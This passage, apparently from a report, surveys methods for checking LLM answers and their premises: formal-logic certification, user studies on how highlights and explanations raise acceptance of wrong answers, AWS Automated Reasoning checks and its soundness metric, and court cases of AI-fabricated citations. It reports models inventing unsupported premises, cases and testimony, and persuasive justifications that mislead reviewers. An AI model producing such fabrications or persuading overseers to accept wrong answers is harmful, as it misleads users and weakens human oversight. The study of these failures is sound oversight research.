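The last row shows the result expected from the blind spot. On short sentences, the small models could describe a formula and translate the description back, so about four out of five wrong formulas passed. On long sentences, they could rarely translate the description back, and nearly all formulas failed. This was not Amrollahi and colleagues' full system, but a stronger model should be better at translating back and therefore let through more wrong formulas of this kind.

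FOL-Proof's perfect scores need some qualification, because the correct ProofWriter formulas in this test were ones the system had already certified. Of all the correct ProofWriter formulas, it accepted 78% and abstained on the rest. Abstentions have a larger effect on whole problems, because a single uncertified premise blocks the answer. When Clark and Katz required a certificate for every formula, all the system's answers were right, but it answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter questions and 56.7% of PrOntoQA questions. It answered 70.2% on RuleTaker, a third collection of artificial problems.

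A certificate also shows only that the formula matches at least one grammatical reading of the sentence. FOL-Proof accepted "some A is not P" as meaning that no A is P, which the grammar allows but few speakers would intend. Someone who knows what the sentence is for still has to choose between the readings.

The system as it stands would probably be of little use for Maria's policy. Its logic has no functions or equality, so it can't express a limit of five days as a number to calculate with. Real contracts would also contain many constructions that its rules don't cover. The principle is still useful without the software because it requires a source sentence for every formula, and a pro rata rule that appeared as a separate premise would not have one.

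FOL-Proof can help a model correct rejected formulas. For 500 rejected translations, simply trying again produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases. Giving the model a short diagnosis of the error raised this to 22.8%, and showing it complete formulas for the closest readings raised it to 62.6%, though the model may then just be copying one of those formulas.

### Sampling several translations

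A model doesn't always make the same mistake, so *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has it write several plans for translating a problem. Each plan lists the things involved and how to express each constraint. The model turns each plan into a program, and a solver finds which of the possible answers fit. A translation is contradictory if no answer fits and ambiguous if more than one does. The system discards both kinds and takes a majority vote among the rest.

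On logic problems from a law school admission test, this procedure raised GPT-4's accuracy from 53.3% with the best earlier translation method to 78.4%. On three easier collections, accuracy was at least 98%. These are old models, but both methods used the same model, so the gain comes from the procedure.

The filter relies on each exam question having exactly one right answer. Outside an exam, a rule may leave a question open, and a faithful translation should then leave it open too. The filter also doesn't catch a wrong translation that leads to a single answer. Maria's question has a single answer whether or not the translation includes the pro rata rule (no with it, yes without it), so both translations pass the filter. If the model adds the rule in most of its samples, the majority vote is no.

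Disagreement between the samples may be more useful to a reviewer than the vote. Kim and colleagues found that a model translated "someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with ∃ in one run and with ∀ in another. When translations differ like this, it is worth having a person read the sentence before a solver uses it. Agreement is weaker evidence, since samples from one model can all share an assumption.

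## What reviewers catch and what they miss

In most of the methods described so far, a person makes the final judgement after reading a flagged premise, a passage or a description of a formula. Even trained professionals can miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and a similar share of the omissions.

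*One note in three* (2026), which examines AI-written clinical notes, cites a vendor's published comparison. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while the vendor's automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same set. The vendor had an interest in that outcome, and some of the extra errors may have been false alarms, but the result fits with what happened to the physicians.

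Newer models still make many errors for reviewers to catch. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on a public test of summarising supplied documents in October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon had a higher rate than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (12.1% against 7.0%). A good deal of fabricated content evidently gets past the people who file court documents, since a public database listed 2,292 cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content by November 2026.

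Developers have tried to help reviewers by changing what appears next to an answer. Some of these displays help reviewers catch errors, and others make them accept more answers.

### Highlights make people faster and more trusting

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses one of them. A program turns the tags into colours, so a reader can see which fact in the question each part of the answer refers to.

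The tags raised the models' accuracy by two to three percentage points on most kinds of task. To test whether the tags also help people, Nguyen and colleagues had 63 students each judge ten answers to questions in school mathematics and reading comprehension. The answers came from a pool of 120, half of which were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see all ten answers with highlights or all ten without. The students had two minutes per answer and could not take notes or look anything up.

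With highlights, the average time per answer fell from 62 to 47 seconds. Students accepted 84.5% of the right answers, compared with 78.8% without highlights. But they recognised only 54.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 72.2% without highlights.

Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as rejected if the student ran out of time, which may have exaggerated this difference. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

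Two of the wrong answers that students accepted show how highlights can hide errors. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the last quarter of a football game. The passage described three, but the model highlighted and counted only two. The other question asked how much more money an organiser needed for a festival that cost ¥420. The organiser had ¥90, and a youth club would pay a fifth of the cost, or ¥84, which left ¥246. The model highlighted the right facts but answered ¥330 because it did not subtract the club's share.

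Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights still improve people's judgements overall, because models are usually right. Their figures imply that this holds if a model is right more than about 75% of the time. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. Highlights would raise the number of correct judgements from about 782 to 815, but also the number of wrong answers accepted from 28 to 45. They would therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than checking a right one twice.

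The calculation assumes that people are as alert when one answer in ten is wrong as they were when half were wrong, which seems optimistic. The answers came from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, and some of their mistakes were arithmetic slips. If newer models make fewer slips, a larger share of the remaining errors may be like the missing field goal.

### Explanations persuade people even when the answer is wrong

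In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 US adults. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta.

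Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Its responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-4o and collected the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
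|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. People agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

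Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

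The benefit of sources was also limited, mainly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When people opened one, they spent about twice as long on the question and got the right answer in 37.0% of the cases where Theta was wrong, compared with 24.2% when they had links but ignored them. People who click may be more careful, so the link may not account for the whole difference. Although the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, people who opened them still gave the wrong answer in nearly two thirds of the cases where Theta was wrong.

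Some participants wrote that answers with sources seemed more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no sources. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. The links did not raise agreement with wrong answers here, though Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or broken links might. Unlike these participants, a reviewer who relies on a model's own citations can't assume that somebody has checked them.

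In an earlier part of the study, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT based its calculation on a false premise, the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer and noticed the mistake only after checking sources. People opened sources about 64% of the time under observation, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

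Nine of the 16 also took ChatGPT's responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. One of them took a citation to mean that the information had come from the cited source. But a source can support an answer without having influenced it, so a reviewer who makes the same assumption may try to fix a passage that the model never used.

### Passages work better than a second opinion

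*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking answers that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. Each of 162 members of the public judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. A third of the participants received the whole article, a third received the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a word search, and a third received an explanation written by a model.

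| Aid | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | About 91% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | About 84% | About 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | About 98% | About 40% |

The last two columns are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%), and the differences were not statistically significant. A company that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that the explanations saved time without doing harm, even while its reviewers missed more than half of the errors.

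The experiment was particularly unfavourable to explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had good reason to read a justification as an independent verdict. In fact, the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one. A model that argued for and against each answer might do less harm.

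People who saw only paragraphs made the opposite error. They rejected about one right answer in six, perhaps because the evidence lay elsewhere in the article. Answers that combined several facts were harder to judge, and people judged these most accurately when they saw the whole article. Short passages are a good first check, but a reviewer needs the full text before concluding that a premise has no support.

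Highlights made people worse at catching errors, but separate passages did not, even though both point to evidence. A likely reason is that highlights sit inside the model's argument and mark what the model treated as important, while readers have to decide for themselves whether a separate passage supports the answer. However, the studies also used different tasks and time limits, and no experiment has compared the two displays directly.

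### Doubt does not always lead to corrections

A detailed display of how a chatbot's answers match their sources may make professionals more sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. The system splits a chatbot's answers and the scientific papers behind them into single claims, then shows which claims in an answer match a claim in the papers, which have no match, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out.

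The participants edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars missions and one defending a paper against criticism. They could question a chatbot about the papers while they worked. Everybody used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface, which linked sentences to passages in the papers, for the other.

Trust in the model was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. The researchers measured reliance as the similarity between the draft and the edited version:

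reliance = 1 − (number of word changes) / (length of the longer text).

A score of 1 means the person changed nothing. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, which is not a meaningful difference. Confidence in the edited text hardly changed either.

More than half of the participants blamed time pressure. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system responded slowly. One person said the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less. Another did not believe everything in the text but considered it "close enough to complete the task at hand". Others complained about the crowded screen, and participants rated PaperTrail as harder to use. Several would have liked to read the papers first because the subject was unfamiliar.

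The study's design may also explain this result. PaperTrail checked the chatbot's answers, but participants were editing a separate draft. An unsupported claim in an answer gave them a reason to distrust the model, but it didn't show them which sentence of the draft to change. They would have had to ask the chatbot about a claim in the draft or find the problem themselves.

The score also doesn't reflect how important an edit is. Deleting a 12-word sentence containing an invented rule from a 300-word draft would lower the score only from 1 to 0.96, even if that were the most important correction to make. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess whether the edits improved the drafts, so some participants may have made few changes but good ones.

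*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of user studies, separates scepticism, verification and reliance. This distinction explains much of why these results seem to disagree. PaperTrail made users more sceptical, and sources increased verification among the minority who opened them. Neither effect guarantees that a reviewer will reject a wrong answer, so a team testing a display should plant errors and count how many its reviewers correct.

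### Why the pro rata rule looks right

In most of these experiments, a careful reader could find a fact or calculation that showed the answer was wrong. Maria's case is harder, because a reviewer who has always worked under pro rata rules may supply the missing rule without noticing.

Suppose a manager reviews the answer "She works three days a week, so her limit is three days." Highlighting would mark "works three days a week" in the same colour in the question and the answer, and that fact would be true. But the question doesn't contain the rule that connects her working days to her leave, and the highlighting wouldn't show that the rule was missing.

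A link would take the manager to the company's real policy on carrying over leave. The policy contains the five-day limit, which would make the answer look well sourced. An explanation would add that three fifths of five is three, which the manager could check and find correct. But neither the link nor the explanation would show that the pro rata rule is missing from the policy.

It also takes more work to notice that something is missing than to confirm that it's there. One sentence can show that a policy contains a rule, but someone has to search the whole policy to show that it doesn't. That can take hours with a long handbook, and a manager who already believes the rule is there has little reason to start.

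The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not be especially bad at noticing omissions, but LLM judges seem to be. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested five kinds of remedy for this problem in clinical notes, and none made detection good enough to use. A fact missing from a note is different from a rule missing from a policy, but this result is a reason not to rely on a second model to notice a missing rule.

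Subject knowledge can help or hurt a reviewer. Someone who knows nothing about leave policies can't tell whether pro rata rules are unusual, and may defer to a confident answer. Someone with 20 years in personnel management knows that such rules are common, and may therefore read one into a policy that lacks it. A newcomer who asks where the rule appears in the policy could do better than either. None of these studies tested reviewers on a missing premise that only some of them believed. A simple experiment would be to give Maria's case to managers from companies with and without pro rata rules.

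### Showing what a rule permits

A display can show a rule's consequences instead of its source. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) does this for access-control policies, which determine who can open which files in a cloud storage system. These policies can be hard to read even when they are short. In one example, a musician's policy first lets everyone read every file, then denies access to everything except certain songs and lyrics. A reader has to combine the two statements to work out what is public.

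The tool PolicySummarizer translates a policy into a mathematical model of the requests it allows and derives an exact pattern for the permitted files. A language model then simplifies the pattern, and a program measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one. If the match falls below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. It can also describe which requests one version of a policy allows and another doesn't.

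Vatsa and colleagues had 41 graduate students and software engineers review policies, first as raw code and then with the tool. One policy contained several strict statements and one broad statement that opened all storage. In another task, participants compared two versions of a policy that looked different but allowed the same access, so the correct answer was that access had not changed.

| Task | Correct with raw code | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
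|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy opens | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name an exposed file outside the intended folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| List access added by the new version | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| List access removed by the new version | 39.0% | 92.7% |

Average time on the comparison fell from 186 to 106 seconds, and participants found the work less mentally demanding. All of them used the tool second, on policies they had already seen, so practice probably explains some of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimated that practice alone might have raised the score on the hardest task to about 70%, still well below 93%. For this estimate, they assumed that people corrected themselves as readily on that task as on an easier one.

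*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites an argument by Fok and Weld (2024) that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because they don't help people check whether an answer is correct. A description of consequences can help with that. The tool does the difficult part, working out how the statements combine, which a list of sources would leave to the reviewer. The reviewer then compares the result with what the company wants.

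A description of what a policy allows has to come from a calculation. Vatsa and colleagues asked language models whether policies would allow particular requests. Reasoning models were right only 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could still write fluent explanations of the same policies.

The comparison with sources and highlights is limited because participants in the other studies had to recognise wrong AI output, whereas PolicySummarizer gave its participants the correct answer. Nobody tested whether they would have noticed a wrong summary, and they might have trusted one as readily as people trusted highlighted answers. An access-control policy is also already written in a formal language, with no unstated assumptions to translate.

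For a leave policy, somebody would first have to translate the text and the model's premises into rules. A program could then list the limit for staff with at least a year's service, with and without the added premise:

| Days worked per week | Limit under the policy as written | Limit with the model's premise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 days | 5 days |
| 4 | 5 days | 4 days |
| 3 | 5 days | 3 days |
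| 2 | 5 days | 2 days |
| 1 | 5 days | 1 day |

A manager who shares the pro rata assumption would probably overlook it in a paragraph of reasoning. In this table, the manager can see that the premise reduces every part-timer's leave and that the policy as written does not. The manager may still think the lower limits are fair, but now has a reason to ask whether the company ever adopted them.

The table works only if the translation keeps the added premise separate. If the model had put the pro rata rule among the company's own rules, both columns would run from five days down to one, and the difference that should alert the manager would disappear.

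## Organising the review and keeping a record

Somebody has to review the company's rules before employees start asking questions, to keep the pro rata rule out of them. One leave policy may apply to thousands of requests, so it is worth its owner spending hours on it. It is mostly the facts that change between requests, such as when Maria joined and how many days she wants to carry over, so somebody has to check those every time.

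Different people are competent to judge different premises. A payroll clerk can confirm Maria's start date but has no authority to decide whether a part-time year counts as a full one. The policy's owner can decide that but may not be able to read a formula.

| Premise | Who can judge it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with a year's service may carry over up to five days | The policy's owner | Once per version of the policy |
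| A part-time year counts as a full year of service | The policy's owner, with legal advice if needed | Once per version of the policy |
| The formula for the limit means the same as the sentence | The owner and someone who reads logic | Whenever either one changes |
| Maria joined in March 2024 | Whoever keeps the personnel records | Every request |
| The company reduces part-timers' limits pro rata | The policy's owner | When the premise first appears |

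Nobody planned for the pro rata premise. If the person handling Maria's request decides on it alone, a colleague may decide the opposite the next day. It is better to send it to the owner and add the answer to the rules, so that later reviewers can look it up.

### From a handbook to tested rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service that divides the work in much this way. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with formal rules extracted from a company's document. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads the document, and language models turn it into variables and if-then rules. The customer then reviews and tests the rules before connecting them to a chatbot. The service returns findings but doesn't block answers itself, so the customer has to program what happens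 next.

The rules come with a "fidelity report", which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes as a way for experts to check the rules without knowing formal logic. The report splits the source document into single statements with line numbers. For each rule, it lists the supporting statements, explains how they support the rule and gives an accuracy score. AWS announced these links to the source text in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (February 2026).

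The report also has two overall scores between 0 and 1. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyFidelityReport* defines coverage as how well the rules cover the statements in the document, and accuracy as how faithfully the rules represent it. The service computes both automatically, before any expert has looked at the rules, so an accuracy score of 0.95 doesn't mean that someone checked the rules and found 95% of them correct.

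Suppose the service had added a pro rata rule to Maria's policy. Coverage could still be perfect, because every sentence in the policy would have a rule. The overall accuracy score should fall, but perhaps not by much if there are 200 other rules. The entry for the pro rata rule would be more useful, because it should have no supporting statement, or only one on a related subject. An owner who reads the entries as well as the scores can see this at a glance.

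Experts can also test the rules. According to AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the service generates scenarios from the rules, and the expert marks whether each one could happen. A scenario might describe an employee with 21 months of service who works three days a week and has a limit of three days. An expert who marks this as impossible has found the extra rule. To test whether the service translates ordinary language correctly, experts can write their own questions and answers with the result they expect.

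Customers can save these tests and run them again after every change. They edit the rules in a draft and give each finished version a number. Nobody can alter a numbered version, so a chatbot connected to version 4 keeps using it while the owner works on version 5.

### What "up to 99%" measures

In 2025 AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". The February 2026 announcement from AWS describes this as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". The service's developers published a more precise claim. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report more than 99% "soundness", which another version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, defines as

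soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved) / (all decisions).

The developers took 563 questions and answers about policy documents and ran each through the service three times, making 1,689 decisions. The service approved 10 wrong answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%. The same results look very different by other measures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong approvals as a share of all decisions | 0.6% |
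| Wrong approvals as a share of all approvals | 5.6% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 1.8% |
| Share of right answers approved | 14.9% |
| Share of all decisions that were correct | 42.4% |

A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, so "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a misleading description. The service approved only about 15% of the correct responses. The 5.6% (about one approval in 18) also matters more than the 0.6% to someone reading an approved answer.

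The developers chose soundness because their customers run chatbots that answer thousands of questions a day and want to know how often the service will approve a wrong answer. They accept that most right answers will need to be revised or passed to a member of staff. The service approved 10 wrong answers and 169 right ones, while a panel of three model judges approved 30 and 366. The developers made the wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by removing a condition. They acknowledge that these may not represent the errors that models make in practice, such as adding a condition that no document contains.

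No expert had reviewed the rules used in that test. In a smaller test on an airline's refund policy, An and colleagues compared the service's original rules with rules that a person had corrected. With the original rules, the service approved 2 of 18 wrong answers and 11 of 44 right ones. With the corrected rules, it approved none of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. The corrections took several hours. Only about a third of the test questions were new to the process, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

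Some of the corrections required knowledge of what the airline meant. Its policy offered a refund for delays of at least five hours but was unclear about whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one. Another rule denied refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, while a later section made an exception for passengers the airline had refused to board. The service had turned the rule and its exception into strict rules that contradicted each other.

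Customers can also have a model rewrite rejected answers until they pass. In the larger test, up to ten rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 10.5% to 23.6%. But the panel of model judges rejected over two fifths of the answers that the service had approved after those rounds. The panel rejects many correct answers, so this doesn't show how many were wrong, but it's a reason to have people check a sample of the rewritten answers.

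### When the service translates a question wrongly

The service must translate every question and answer as well as the rules. Several models translate each question and answer separately, and a solver compares their formulas. If too few agree, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows the competing readings. The chatbot can then ask the user which reading is right.

If every model makes the same mistake, the service reports full confidence. An employee might write, "I've been here 14 months, apart from three months off in the middle," at a company that counts only continuous service. If all the models record 14 months, the solver will correctly conclude that someone with 14 months of service may carry over leave, and the employee will get the wrong answer along with a valid proof. AWS advises customers to describe each variable in detail, for instance as complete months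 of continuous employment, which makes this mistake less likely.

The service can also fail to translate part of a question. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim a homework extension. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the service may approve the claim. It should list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it didn't translate, but a customer who looks only at the verdict will miss that warning.

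Sometimes the rules neither prove an answer nor rule it out. The service then gives one situation in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong, and the difference between them can point to a missing premise. An and colleagues use a made-up park as an example. Entry costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough:

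(50 × 0.75 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75.

She can get in, although she seems to be 35 cents short and two Claude models approved the answer "no". Visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar and pay part of the fee with it. Doing so lowers the discount to 25%, which makes the fee $38.125. She can pay $9 for $15 of credit and cover the remaining $23.125 in cash. With 10% tax on the $32.125 she spends, the total is $35.34.

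That conclusion rests on the premise that the 10% tax applies to what she spends. If it applies to the fee of $38.125 instead, the total is $35.94 and "no" is correct. The policy applies the tax to "the final expense", which could mean either. Neither a solver nor a reviewer who is good at arithmetic can settle this, so somebody has to ask the park.

### How many unsupported premises get through

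A calculation with invented numbers shows how the division of work affects the result. Suppose an answer relies on 40 premises, each with an independent 5% chance of being unsupported. On average, two will be unsupported, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

A reviewer who checks all 40 and catches 70% of the unsupported ones leaves 0.6 on average. The chance that at least one gets through is

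1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.30)⁴⁰ = 45%.

Now suppose an automatic filter flags 80% of the unsupported premises and 10% of the supported ones, and the reviewer checks only those. The reviewer then checks an average of 1.6 + 3.8 = 5.4 premises instead of 40. The filter misses 0.4 unsupported premises on average, and the reviewer misses 30% of the other 1.6, or 0.48. In total, an average of 0.88 go undetected, and the chance that at least one does rises to 59%.

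The reviewer might use the time saved to check each flagged premise more carefully. Catching 87.5% of the unsupported ones among them, instead of 70%, would bring the total back down to 0.6. But even a perfect reviewer couldn't get it below 0.4, because the filter has already let that many through.

These figures assume that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. In practice, both may take a pro rata rule for granted. The table compares unrelated mistakes with an extreme case in which the reviewer would miss everything the filter misses. In the last row, the policy's owner correctly settles every doubt.

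| Arrangement | Premises the reviewer checks | Unsupported premises left, unrelated mistakes | Unsupported premises left, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reviewer checks only what the filter flags | 5.4 | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| Reviewer checks everything, and the owner settles anything that either the reviewer or the filter rejects | 40 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

Mistakes shared by the filter and the reviewer do no extra harm when the filter decides what the reviewer sees, because the filter hides only premises that the reviewer would have accepted anyway. They matter when a company relies on the filter as a second opinion. An unsupported premise has an 11% chance of getting past both if their mistakes are unrelated, and a 33% chance if they are shared. A second check is therefore more useful if it works differently from the first, for example by requiring a source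 sentence for every rule.

A company can estimate how many unsupported premises its filter misses by having people check a sample of the premises the filter didn't flag. In this example, only about 1.2% of those are unsupported, so the sample has to cover many answers, because a few checks on one answer would probably find nothing.

Reviewing the rules in advance also lowers the chance of an unsupported premise. If 30 of the 40 premises are rules that the owner has correctly approved, only ten facts remain to be checked. The chance that at least one of them is unsupported is 40% before review and 14% after. However, a wrong rule that the owner has approved will affect every answer that uses it, so it makes sense to have two people check the rules even if only one checks the facts.

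### What to write down

A year later, someone may want to know why Maria's answer changed from no to yes. An entry for the pro rata premise could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | The company reduces part-timers' carry-over limits pro rata |
| Where it appeared | Step 3 of the model's answer to Maria, 8 December 2025 |
| Support | No passage found in version 4 of the leave policy |
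| Influence | Premise absent in 19 of 20 runs without "works three days a week" |
| What depended on it | The three-day limit and the refusal |
| Decision | Rejected, because the company has never adopted such a rule |
| Decided by | Owner of the leave policy, 9 December 2025 |
| Follow-up | Answer changed to yes, new test added for part-time staff |

The entry keeps support and influence separate, so a later reader can tell why the owner rejected the premise and what may have prompted the premise. It also gives the reason for the decision. If the company adopts a pro rata rule in 2027, a reader will see that the rejection was based on the old policy. The line on what depended on the premise lets the company find other answers to correct if the owner turns out to be wrong.

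The record should also include the name of the model, a copy of the source text and the question in the user's own words, which reviewers need to check whether the service translated it correctly. For approved answers, AWS recommends keeping the rules that proved the answer, each with an identifier and version number, so that someone can repeat the proof.

### What duties to review have achieved in law

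Lawyers were responsible for their court filings long before they used chatbots, so their experience is some evidence of what a duty to review achieves. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

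Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, the latter according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. *GauntletScore* gives a November figure of 2,292, which appears to be a later count from the same database.

Vaquill counted 885 entries for the United States involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October, so the duty to check filings hasn't stopped lawyers from submitting invented authorities. The counts don't show whether lawyers have become more careless, because nobody knows how many used AI or how many found the errors before filing.

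Some lawyers have removed a false citation and kept the premise that depended on it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from 2025, lawyers deleted invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that the cases were meant to support. The court called this a coverup. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations he had attributed to real cases didn't exist, then removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

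Invented facts require a different check. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony in that case. A search of legal databases wouldn't catch this, so reviewers need to compare the testimony with the trial record. Output from specialised research tools also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal tools that retrieve documents.

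Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its guidance *Effective supervision* in June 2026, mainly because of a court ruling on what unqualified staff may do (SRA, 2026). The guidance's short passage on AI requires appropriate human review of AI-assisted work and makes an authorised person responsible for it, but doesn't specify how much to check.

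The SRA's general advice on supervising people fills some of that gap. Supervisors need enough expertise to understand the work, and firms should be able to show why they chose their arrangements. A supervisor who checks only a sample should include work that nobody asked them to look at. For AI-assisted work, that would mean sampling premises that the filter didn't flag. The SRA also considers a small sample inadequate for high-risk work, even if there are too many files to realistically check them all.

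One of the SRA's fictional case studies shows why approving rules once isn't enough. A firm used a template to advise clients on leases from a housing developer. The developer changed its terms, but the firm kept using the old template. The supervising partner didn't check the advice that went out, and nobody noticed the problem for more than five years.

The SRA's *Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, warns solicitors to make sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant and supports the argument. Supervisors may be in breach if a false citation reaches a court without adequate review, and relying on AI is no defence. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to the New Law Journal.

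The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.
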